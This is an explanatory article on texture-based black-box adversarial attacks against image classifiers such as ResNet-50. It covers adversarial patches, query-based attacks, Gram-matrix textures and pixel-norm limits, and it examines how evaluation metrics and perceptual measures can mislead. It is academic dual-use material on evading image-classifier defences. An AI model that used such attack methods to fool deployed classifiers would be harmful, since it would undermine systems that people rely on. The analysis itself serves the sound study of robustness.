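# Texture-based black-box attacks on image classifiers and the defences they evade

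## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and black-box access

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A texture-based black-box attack makes the classifier give a wrong label by adding a visual pattern, such as fur, scales or woven cloth, to a few small regions of the picture or faintly to all of it. "Black-box" means that the attacker can see the classifier's outputs but not its internal parameters. These attacks attract interest largely because engineers designed many of the best-known defences for a different kind of tampering, in which every pixel changes by an amount too small to notice.

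### From pixels to probabilities

A typical classifier takes a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. Each of the 50,176 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network transforms that list, layer by layer, into one raw score per category, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

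p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose a classifier had only three categories, leopard, vase and sandwich, and gave a photograph logits of 3, 1 and 0. The softmax would convert these to 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the classifier would label the photograph "leopard", the category with the highest probability.

Training sets the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. The training program shows the network labelled images and computes an error called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The oldest attacks rely on the same calculation, applied to pixels instead of weights.

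Most of the results discussed here concern ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly recognition contest based on it, which began in 2010. The version in common use has 1,000 categories and more than 1.2 million training images. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) lists "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard" among the categories and notes that the labels came largely from crowd workers.

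The two most important families of network are convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs). A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and applies the same filter at every position. Later layers combine the responses of earlier ones and so cover larger regions. ResNet-50, the most common target in this literature, is a convolutional network with 50 layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) describe its design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on 224 by 224 crops of ImageNet photographs. Its shortcut connections carry a block's input around the block and add it back to the output. A ViT cuts the image into square tiles (16 pixels on a side in the common ViT-B/16) and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information between any pair of tiles.

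### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. For images, the term usually also implies that a person would still recognise the picture.

The starting date depends on what one counts. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, mention a claim that reaches back to 2004 and the evasion of e-mail spam filters, and put the first demonstration on convolutional networks in 2013, in work by Szegedy and colleagues. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single pass forward and backward through the network. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to every pixel value of an image x, and moves each value by a fixed small step ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

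x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

No pixel value changes by more than ε. This cap limits a pixel norm, which measures the size of a change as a single number, and most later attacks and defences adopted such a limit. Projected gradient descent, which repeats the gradient step many times, became the standard stronger version.

Researchers also developed attacks that visibly alter the image. In 2016, Fawzi and Frossard showed that plain rectangles, placed by random sampling, could change a classifier's label. A year later, Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a localised region whose pixels the attacker can set to any values. In *PatchAttack* (2020), Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues filled patches with textures and searched for effective ones using only the classifier's output scores.

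### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. Few commercial operators would disclose this information, so much of the research has shifted to attackers who know less.

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes up for the missing gradients by using those of a substitute network. The attacker obtains or trains the substitute, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting image to the target in the hope that it fools both networks. The attacker may never query the target before this final attempt. But the substitute has to resemble the target, and Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that training one for an ImageNet-scale classifier takes substantial resources.

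An attacker can instead query the target model many times and learn from its outputs. A query is one image submitted to the model. In score-based attacks, the model returns class probabilities, so the attacker can tell that a change lowered "leopard" from 84% to 79% even though the label stayed the same. In decision-based attacks, the model returns only the top label, so the attacker can't see such changes in probability. Lee and colleagues report that decision-based attacks often need tens of thousands of very similar queries. The model's owner can hinder score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them.

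Real services tend to return more than a single label but less than a full set of scores. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks by what each assumes about the attacker, and observed that deployed classifiers often return scores for only the few most likely labels. Google's vision service uses tens of thousands of labels, so reporting a score for every one would serve little purpose. Clarifai, another commercial provider, returned scores for at most 200. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) also found partial scores common among computer-vision services, while many other AI services return only a label.

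Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed explicitly for this middle case, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). The same paper also handles a service that returns a ranked list of k labels without scores. The attack assigns the image a value of k minus the target label's rank, then averages this value over many slightly noisy copies of the image to get a graded signal. Suya and colleagues built a stronger attack for the case where only the top label's score is visible. It beat the 2018 method, but a decision-based attack that doesn't use the score mostly beat both.

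Most texture attacks that paste patches are score-based, and their published tests assume that the classifier returns all 1,000 probabilities. This assumption favours an attacker who wants one particular wrong label, because a service that returns only its five most likely labels will usually not show that label's probability at the start of the attack.

### Targeted and untargeted goals

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which researchers usually pick at random for each image.

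In the three-category example, an untargeted attacker succeeds by lowering the probability of "leopard" until either of the other categories overtakes it. Attackers commonly measure progress by the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the others. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. An attacker targeting "sandwich" has to raise its probability from 4.2% to above those of both other categories. With 1,000 categories, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attacker needs a specific one.

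Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced Patch-RS, which searches for a single effective patch by random trial and error. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reprints its results against ResNet-50 with a patch covering 1% of the image and a limit of 10,000 queries. Patch-RS succeeded on 88.2% of images in the untargeted setting and 10.8% in the targeted one, so a success rate means little unless the attack's goal is also given.

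### How to read the results

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal within its budget. Average queries is the mean number of queries the attack makes per image. The area covered is the number of overwritten pixels divided by all pixels in the image, so a 20 by 20 patch on a 224 by 224 image covers 400 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.8%.

Area figures need careful reading because some authors fix the area beforehand and others measure it afterwards. In one setting, Yang and colleagues allow up to four patches of 4% each, a ceiling of 16%, and report an average of 5.06% on ResNet-50, since most images need only one or two patches. Gupta and colleagues stop adding marks once the average area over a whole batch of images reaches the threshold, so their "1%" does not cap the area marked on any single image.

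Some papers report the classifier's accuracy after the attack instead of the success rate. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% can overstate the success rate if the sample includes images that the classifier already got wrong. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 ImageNet images at random without discarding such images. ResNet-50 labelled 72.8% of the sample correctly before the attack and 0.3% after it. Subtraction gives a success rate of 99.7%, but the attack broke 725 of the 728 images that were initially classified correctly, or 99.6%.

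The discrepancy is trivial here only because the attack was so effective. An attack that did nothing would leave accuracy at 72.8%, and the same subtraction would give it a 27.2% success rate. It is safer to divide the drop in accuracy by the accuracy before the attack. Croce and colleagues calculate "success rate" only over images that the classifier initially got right, and use "robust error" to count every mistake, including those it would have made without the attack.

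Query averages are harder to compare, because authors treat failed attacks differently. Gupta and colleagues count each failed attack as using the full query budget. Under that rule, Patch-RS averages 9,359 queries out of a budget of 10,000, with a targeted success rate of 10.8%. The 89.2% of images on which it fails contribute 8,920 to that average, so successful attacks take about 4,100 queries each. Halving the budget lowers the average to 4,790 without making the attack more efficient.

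Leaving failures out of the average query count creates the opposite distortion, because an attack that fails on hard images then looks faster. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports an example from a comparison on ResNet-50. Its own score-based method averaged 616 queries per success, against 582 for a rival called SimBA-DCT, but it failed on 0.7% of images and SimBA-DCT on 12.7%. Its average therefore included hard images that were left out of SimBA-DCT's. On the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT 563.

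Averaging queries over every image can still mislead if an attack can stop early. Croce and colleagues tested the texture attack of Yang and colleagues with a single patch, in targeted attacks on VGG, a convolutional network. It succeeded on 5.1% of images and used an average of 29,934 of the 50,000 queries allowed. A competing method succeeded on 23.9% and averaged 44,134. The texture attack stops when progress stalls, so its lower average reflects abandoned attempts more than efficiency.

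Success rates from different papers may not be comparable because they can be measured under different conditions. Mahmood and Rathbun check whether each reported success rate requires a wrong label, a fixed number of queries, and a limit on the size of the change. They contrast the Square Attack's 92.2% on one network with a higher rate for another attack, ZO-ADMM, on the same network, but only the Square Attack's figure is restricted to changes below a set size. Many of these studies also use 500 images, which at a success rate near 90% gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points from sampling alone, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one attack is better.

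### The argument about texture

The case for expecting texture attacks to work against defended classifiers appears in Yang and colleagues, who combine an observation about networks with an observation about defences. Texture here means a visual pattern described by local statistics that stay the same wherever in the region one measures them: a leopard's spots, as opposed to its outline. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

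1. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture when they assign a label.
2. Standard defences cover only changes that are small in a pixel norm.
3. Therefore attacks that add texture get past those defences.

Yang and colleagues support the first premise by citing experiments by Geirhos and colleagues on networks trained on ImageNet. The second premise is about how engineers train and test defences, and it does not depend on the first. The conclusion makes a forecast and also attributes the attacks' success to their texture. From this, Yang and colleagues derived the testable prediction that a network trained to recognise objects by shape should be the best defence available.

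## What a texture is and how it is measured

Most people would call gravel or woven cloth a texture, but not a single stone or a house. The statistical definition of texture makes this distinction by requiring stationarity, which means that local statistics stay the same throughout a region. In a photograph of gravel, the lower left corner has about the same mix of edges, greys and pebble sizes as the upper right, even though the pebbles themselves differ.

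From 1962, the vision researcher Bela Julesz described textures as families of patterns that share local regularities. He conjectured that the statistics of small groups of pixels are enough to specify a texture. Later models computed their statistics from filter responses instead of raw pixels. Portilla and Simoncelli's 2000 model, which vision researchers still use, applies filters that respond to edges of various sizes and orientations, much as cells early in the visual system do.

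### The Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-designed filters with those of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise ImageNet objects. A layer with N filters turns an image into N feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly one filter responds at each position. Write F_ik for the response of filter i at position k. The Gram matrix of the layer is then

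G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

A diagonal entry, such as G₁₁, measures how strongly one feature responds over the whole image. An off-diagonal entry, such as G₁₂, is large when two features respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over every position, the matrix does not record where in the image the features responded.

Take a strip of four positions and two features, one responding to vertical edges and the other to orange.

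| Arrangement | Vertical edge | Orange | G₁₁ | G₁₂ | G₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two halves | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Coinciding | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The alternating strip and the strip in two halves look different but have the same Gram matrix. The coinciding strip, whose vertical edges are all orange, has a different one. Each feature's average response is one half in all three strips, so averages alone do not distinguish them.

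To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues first compute the Gram matrices of a source image at several layers. They then feed the network an image of random noise, compute its Gram matrices Ĝ, and measure the mismatch at each layer with M positions:

E = Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)² / (4N²M²)

The total loss is a weighted sum of these layer losses. Its gradient with respect to the pixels shows how to change the noise to reduce the mismatch. The program makes that change and repeats the process until the matrices agree. White-box attacks also use the gradient with respect to the pixels, but with a different loss. In the example above, the loss between the alternating and coinciding strips is 8/256, or about 0.03. The loss between the alternating strip and the two halves is zero, so a program given either as its source could equally produce the other.

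Matching only the lowest layer gives little more than coloured noise, while matching every layer up to the fourth pooling stage gives images almost indistinguishable from many natural textures. Matching all these layers takes about 852,000 numbers, more than five times as many as a 224 by 224 colour picture contains. Most of them are redundant, since about 177,000 did nearly as well and the method still worked with about 10,000.

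A Gram matrix also depends on the features used to compute it, so two images can match as textures under one set of features and differ under another. In *GramStatTexNet*, DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026) used Gabor filters, which are small striped wave patterns of known size, orientation and colour. They got textures of similar quality to the VGG-19 version with 28,929 statistics, a thirtieth as many. The Gabor textures scored better on measures of visual structure in 32 to 46 of 47 texture categories, depending on the measure, while the VGG-19 textures scored better on measures that rely on deep networks. It isn't clear that the features need training. Gatys and colleagues found that synthesis failed when they gave the VGG network random weights, but DuTell and colleagues report that a later method with a single layer of random filters slightly outperformed their own.

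### Definitions based on what people see

In *Textures vs Non-Textures*, Kurosawa, Orima and colleagues (2021) tested whether the statistical definition fits ordinary judgement. Eight observers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, sorted 500 photographs into textures and non-textures. In a separate block of trials, they judged whether a version re-created from Portilla and Simoncelli's statistics looked like the original. The two judgements correlated at 0.92, which suggests that people call an image a texture, more or less, when its statistics are enough to re-create its appearance.

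Researchers who test what classifiers rely on need a definition that separates texture from other cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture by repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail. It treats shape (outlines and the arrangement of parts) and colour as separate cues. Its texture score combines the variance of pixel values in small neighbourhoods with the energy in the image's finest detail. Cutting photographs into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the squares leaves this score unchanged and lowers the paper's shape score to 18% of its original value. However, a crisp outline also raises the texture score, because it produces local variance and fine detail, even though the definition counts outlines as shape.

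*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat. A texture doesn't have to be finely detailed. To produce texture images, Kim and colleagues cut patches of four sizes from the interior of an object, avoiding its outline, and rearranged them. People named the right class for 87% of these images, but for only 42% of the textures in an older, widely used test set. Geirhos and colleagues had made that set by style transfer, a technique that keeps the layout of one photograph while matching the Gram matrices of another. Part of the gap comes from the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues picked categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs, while the older set includes boats and cars, which are hard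 to recognise from their painted metal alone.

A texture can also be generated from a formula instead of a photograph, so it contains no trace of a photographed object's outline or colouring. Victor and Conte's method fixes the correlations within 2 by 2 blocks of black and white pixels and leaves everything else as random as possible. Attacks that cover a whole image usually use Perlin noise or Gabor noise, which also come from formulas.

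### How far network measures depart from human perception

Two studies from 2026 suggest that convolutional networks organise textures differently from people. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gram matrices group textures as people do. They took 5,640 photographs from 47 categories that people had labelled with words such as "striped", "scaly" and "blotchy". For each of 12 networks, they computed Gram matrices at five depths and used a clustering program to sort the images into 47 groups by the distances between their matrices. They then measured how much an image's group reveals about its human label. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits of information. The best networks reached about 2.7, which is what sorting the images without error into six or seven broad classes would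 give.

The networks that best predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition did not group textures better either, although with 12 networks only a strong relationship would have been visible. One possible explanation for the shortfall is that some of the labels, such as "striped", "lined" and "banded", are close to synonyms. Another is that a clustering program uses only the overall distance between two matrices, so a classifier trained on the same matrices might recover more of the human categories.

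The other study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), compared four types of texture: photographs, VGG-19 syntheses, Portilla–Simoncelli syntheses, and Victor and Conte's black-and-white patterns. Its 51 participants saw three textures at a time for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. They spotted the black-and-white patterns easily and often confused the other types. Three vision transformers' representations of the types tracked these confusions, and VGG-19's did not. But the correlation rests on six pairs of texture types and a single convolutional network. It also concerns VGG-19's activations rather than the Gram matrix computed from them, so it is weaker evidence about the Gram matrix than the clustering result.

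A poor match with human perception does not weaken an attack, because a pattern that the network classifies as leopard works whether or not a person would agree. But the mismatch means that "leopard texture" describes what VGG-19 computes, which may differ from what a person sees in the patch.

### Hard cases

The definitions agree on gravel. They come apart on several things that attackers actually paste on pictures. The table applies each definition as worded.

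| Case | Same statistics throughout | Fine, repetitive surface detail | Repeats at several patch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey square | Yes, trivially | No | Only as a blank |
| Honeycomb | Yes, over many cells | Yes, unless the cells are large | Yes |
| Leopard spots | Yes, over many spots | Yes | Yes, if each patch holds several spots |
| Crop containing one eye | No | In the surrounding fur or skin | No |
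| Many small coloured strokes | Depends on placement | Detail yes, repetition not always | Depends on density |

A plain grey square passes the statistical test for texture because every measurement inside it is identical. In everyday usage it has no texture, and Yang and colleagues describe their single-colour patches as having no pattern. The everyday usage is better here because comparing plain patches with textured ones only makes sense if the plain ones do not count as texture. Even a plain square adds some shape to the picture, since its border has four straight edges and four corners.

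Kim and colleagues give honeycomb as an example of texture, but Gram matrices handle very regular patterns badly. Gatys and colleagues noticed failures of their Gram-matrix method on man-made structures such as brick walls. *Maximum entropy methods for texture synthesis* (2019) reports that both this method and its own fail on most highly regular textures, although the Gram-matrix method reproduced one brick image very well. This is probably because keeping rows of cells in line requires comparing distant points, and a Gram matrix captures only relations that fit inside a single feature's field of view. Comparing feature maps with shifted copies of themselves gave the best results, but required far more numbers than the image contains.

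Leopard spots satisfy every definition of texture as long as the region is big enough. A patch that holds only one spot shows just a dark blob with an outline. A network tested in *Interpreting the decisions of CNNs via influence functions* identified leopard from a patch of fur alone with a score of 0.90, and zebra with 0.93.

Coloured strokes form a texture in the strict sense if the attacker scatters them evenly and draws their colours and angles from the same distribution across the whole image. If the attacker instead places each stroke where it disrupts the classifier most, the statistics will usually vary across the image, making the result closer to a collection of small shapes.

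Eyes are the hardest feature in texture attacks to label as texture or shape. A single eye doesn't repeat, so it is local shape under both perceptual definitions. But a texture synthesised from photographs of animals can contain one or many eyes, and a patch cut from that texture may show just one.

### How shape and colour get into synthetic textures

The Gram matrix discards the position of each feature but keeps what the feature detects. Suppose the four-position strip had a third feature that responds wherever a vertical edge has orange immediately to its right. It would respond twice in the alternating strip but only once in the strip with two halves, so the enlarged Gram matrix would distinguish two arrangements that the smaller one could not. Deep layers contain many features like this, which combine simpler ones over wider areas, so matching the Gram matrices of those layers restores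 a good deal of local layout.

Gatys and colleagues saw the effect when they used an ordinary ImageNet photograph as the source. The synthetic version kept small regions intact but scrambled their arrangement, and matching more layers made the intact regions larger. VGG-19's first filters take the red, green and blue values directly as input, so the matrices also record which colours occur and which patterns they accompany. In their comparison of texture types, de Paolis and colleagues note that the VGG-19 syntheses preserve the source's colours and most of its recognisable content.

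Much information about the object survives as well. When Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer, its top-five accuracy on ImageNet was 87.7%, against 88.6% for the full network. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that the closely related VGG-16 scored 79.4% on texturised photographs and 90.1% on the originals. People do worse on such images, but observers in *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* (Henderson, Park and colleagues, 2025) could tell some object categories apart even from the simplest texturised images, and did better in colour than in greyscale.

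Critics found the same leakage in the style-transfer test images. Burgert and colleagues point out that the supposed texture cues include colour, contours and parts of silhouettes. Kim and colleagues found that how well networks recognised a class from its transferred texture correlated with how well they recognised it from silhouettes and edge drawings, which show only shape. The two should have been unrelated if the textures contained no shape. Their cut-and-rearrange method reduces the problem, but they still call the complete separation of texture from shape an open challenge.

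Yang and colleagues synthesised their patch textures from VGG-19 Gram matrices of photographs of the target class, using one layer from each of the first four blocks. Given VGG-19's filter and pooling sizes, a feature in the deepest of these layers responds to a square 84 pixels wide. A patch covering 4% of a 224 by 224 picture is only about 45 pixels wide, so one feature can cover the whole patch and the texture can include an intact eye, ear or fin.

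Such an attack can fairly be called "texture-based" if texture means whatever a Gram matrix records. But the patches contain the typical local appearance of a class, including its colours and possibly some of its parts, so the way they are made does not show that the attack works through texture alone. The same patches could fool a classifier that depended on small shapes and ignored surface pattern, so a high success rate is weak evidence that classifiers rely on texture. Shuffling the pixels within a patch would keep its colours but destroy its pattern and parts. Any remaining success would have to come from colour, the noise that shuffling creates, or the patch covering part of the picture.

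## Measuring a change by pixel norm, area and perceived difference

The second premise of the argument about texture is that standard defences cover only changes that are small in a pixel norm. The changes a defence covers depend on the norm its designers chose and the limit they set. A textured patch can far exceed that limit, but a plain grey square can too. A test of the argument therefore has to separate the effect of a change's size from the effect of its texture.

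### Pixel norms

Subtracting the original picture from the altered one leaves a list of differences d, with 150,528 entries for a 224 by 224 colour image. A norm reduces this list to one number:

L∞ = max |d_i|

L2 = √(Σ d_i²)

L0 = the number of pixels with any change

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm grows with the number of changed values and the size of each change. The L0 norm is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed.

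A patch 45 pixels wide and 45 high covers 2,025 pixels, or 4.0% of the image, and contains 6,075 colour values. If the patch changes each value by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, its L-infinity norm is 0.4 and its L2 norm is 0.4 × √6,075, or about 31. Common limits for ImageNet defences are an L2 norm of 3.0 and an L-infinity norm of 4/255, or about 0.016. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) used the L-infinity limit to choose a defended classifier from RobustBench, a public ranking. The patch's norms are about 10 times the L2 limit and 25 times the L-infinity limit.

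| Change to a 224 by 224 image | Pixels changed | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Every value moved by 4/255 | 50,176 | 0.016 | 6.1 |
| Every value in a 45 by 45 patch moved by 0.4 | 2,025 | 0.4 | 31 |

The figure of 0.4 is only an illustration, since a grey patch over grey tarmac changes little. But few visible patches would fit under these limits. With an L2 norm of 3.0, a 45 by 45 pixel patch could change each value by only about 0.038, or 10/255. A patch that changed every value by 0.4 could be only 4 by 4 pixels.

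### Sets of permitted changes

Each limit defines a set of altered images that the attacker may use. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, write this set as a neighbourhood of the original image x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : D(x, x′) ≤ ε }

D is the chosen measure of distance and ε is the limit. The shape of the allowed set depends on D, and neither the L-infinity set nor the L2 set contains the other. Moving every value by 4/255 is allowed under the L-infinity limit, but its L2 norm of 6.1 is twice the L2 limit. Turning one pixel from black to white is allowed under the L2 limit but far exceeds the L-infinity limit.

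A guarantee for one set of changes applies to another only where the two sets overlap. For example, a classifier that withstands every change with an L2 norm up to 3.0 also withstands every change with an L-infinity norm up to just under 2/255, because changing all 150,528 values by that amount gives an L2 norm of 3.0. Robustness to changes outside the overlap has to be tested.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran such tests on a 100-category subset of ImageNet and set the attack strengths so that people would find the changes about equally visible. A classifier trained on L-infinity attacks kept 55.7% accuracy against L-infinity attacks but only 3.7% against L2 attacks. A classifier trained on L2 attacks kept 41.0% accuracy against L2 attacks and also kept 46.1% against L-infinity attacks.

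Area limits restrict where the attacker may change the image, but not by how much. They are also narrower than an L0 limit, which would let the attacker scatter 2,025 altered pixels across the picture instead of keeping them in one 45 by 45 block. PatchCleanser is a certified defence whose guarantee assumes an area limit. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it certifies 62.1% of ImageNet predictions as correct against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels (about 32 by 32 on a 224 by 224 image), wherever the attacker puts it. The guarantee does not cover a 45 by 45 patch, two separate patches, or a faint texture over the whole image.

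### Perceived difference

Researchers adopted small pixel norms largely to approximate changes that people cannot see. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of those used them because other papers had.

A pixel norm can overstate or understate the difference people see. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel flips every value. The L2 norm of the change is 388, the largest possible, yet the picture looks the same and its texture has not changed. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can alter what people see while keeping the norm small. Using a single limit for all pictures adds to the problem. Liu, Zhang and Zhang instead give each image its own limit, the smallest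 that fools a network they hold back for this check.

Learned perceptual distance is an attempt to measure visible difference directly. The best-known version is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. A program feeds both images through a trained network, rescales the features at each position to unit length, and takes the squared differences between the two images. As *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes it, the distance is a weighted sum:

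LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij · MSE(x̂_ij, ŷ_ij)

MSE is the mean squared difference over all positions in feature map j of layer i, and w_ij is that map's weight. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements, of which they collected 484,000. In most trials, people saw a small piece of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original.

LPIPS compares features at matching positions, whereas a Gram matrix sums over positions. Two crops of the same gravel can therefore have nearly equal Gram matrices but a large LPIPS distance.

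The evidence on how well LPIPS matches human vision is mixed. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether they were the same. The share who answered "different" correlated with LPIPS at 0.94. But this correlation is between averages for seven kinds of attack at three strengths, so it is weak evidence about individual images. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 automatic measures image by image, and even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* also advises against using network features to define a small change.

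An attacker can also exploit LPIPS. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructs pairs of images that look different to people but are close in LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* (2023) does roughly the reverse, changing each value by at most 0.05 to produce a large LPIPS distance.

Even so, LPIPS can match human perception where a pixel norm does not. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) compared two kinds of 84 by 84 pixel patch, each covering 14% of the image. One attack could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. The other had no such limit, but put its changes where the picture was already busy and preserved each pixel's base colour. The 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, spotted the limited patches 94.5% of the time and the unlimited ones 4.2% of the time. LPIPS ranked the two attacks in the same order, with an average distance within the patch on ResNet-50 of 0.24 for the limited attack and 0.12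 for the unlimited one.

### Separating texture from size

Attacks on classifiers fall into four groups, depending on whether they add a texture and whether they keep the change within a small pixel norm.

| | Within a small pixel norm | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Textured** | Faint procedural noise, such as Perlin or Gabor noise | Patches of class texture; texture transferred from another photograph |
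| **Not textured** | Ordinary gradient noise | Grey or coloured patches; painted strokes |

"Small" here means within the limit of the defence under test. Noise with an L-infinity norm of 8/255 belongs on the left for a defence built to withstand 8/255, but on the right for one built to withstand 4/255. Strokes count as untextured here unless the attacker scatters them evenly.

Arguments about texture usually compare attacks that differ in both texture and size. Suppose a defence stops gradient noise but fails against patches of leopard fur. Either difference could explain the result. Comparing the fur with a grey patch tests texture while holding size roughly constant. To test size, the fur can be compared with faint procedural noise, which also has some texture. Even then, the patches should match in area, position and colour as far as possible.

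An attack that exceeds the norm limit can succeed without adding texture, but it doesn't always. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255. An attack that recolours regions of the image fooled it on 92.2% of images without adding texture. A simpler attack that shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image succeeded on only 14.2%.

Matching attacks for size is also difficult, because two attacks with similar L-infinity norms can have very different L2 norms. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) strengthened a gradient attack until its average L-infinity norm was 0.21, close to the 0.20 of one version of their texture-transfer attack. On their L2 scale, the gradient attack was still nearly three times as large, at 0.118 against 0.041. People found the textured images more natural,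 perhaps partly because the changes to those images had a smaller L2 norm.

### Whether the true label survives

A small pixel norm also usually ensures that the attack has caused a real error, because if nobody can see the change, the picture still shows the same object and any new label is wrong. A larger change can alter what the picture shows. If an attacker pasted a photograph of a sandwich over an entire leopard picture, the classifier would correctly label the result "sandwich".

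Fazlija and colleagues set three conditions for a successful attack without a norm limit, starting from an image that the classifier labels correctly:

1. People most often give the altered image the same label as the original.
2. The classifier gives it a different label.
3. People rate altered images about as genuine as untouched ones.

Most patch attacks do not meet the third condition, because anyone can see the patch. They must still meet the first, which a patch can violate by hiding the object or adding another one.

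The main risk with plain patches is that they hide the object. Yang and colleagues argue that a single-colour patch can only remove information. A 45 by 45 grey square takes up 4% of the image, but it can cover a bird 40 pixels across. If the bird was sitting on a fence, "fence" is then a fair label for what remains. Average area does not show such cases, because they depend on the object's size and position. In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues ran Fawzi and Frossard's grey-rectangle attack on ResNet-50 with a chosen target label. It covered 71.5% of the image, and they did not consider it a successful attack.

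Moving the patch helps to show whether it changes the label by hiding the object, since a patch in the background hides none of it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) introduces PatchMap, which pastes ten fixed patches on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, at three sizes from 10 to 50 pixels and at positions two pixels apart.

A patch could still add a second class to the image. This objection applies more strongly to texture patches, because Kim and colleagues found that people can often recognise a class from its texture alone. A viewer who sees recognisable lionfish skin next to a vase might accept either label, but ImageNet's scoring allows only one label per photograph and counts "lionfish" as an error.

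The strictest rule comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a contest to break classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. At least three people judge each submitted image, and all must be certain that it shows one of the two and contains no depiction of the other. The object must also fill at least half the image, lie wholly inside the frame and be unobstructed. A patch that overlaps the bird therefore disqualifies the image, as does a patch of bicycle texture in the background if even one judge suspects that it shows a bicycle.

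Most human studies of large changes ask whether an image looks altered or realistic, rather than what it shows. The 346 participants in Fazlija and colleagues' study rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Images from the six attacks averaged between −1.7 and −0.5, and untouched images between 0.6 and 1.0, so people noticed all six attacks. These ratings test the third condition but not the first. Dutta and Zhang asked which image was adversarial, and Bhattad and colleagues asked which looked more realistic. Yang and colleagues' main results give accuracy, area and queries, but no human labels. It is safe to assume that people can still recognise a leopard that fills the frame when there is one small patch beside it. When several patches cover parts of a small object, the only way to know whether people still recognise it is to show them the altered image and ask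 what it is.

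## Attacks that paste class textures chosen from a dictionary

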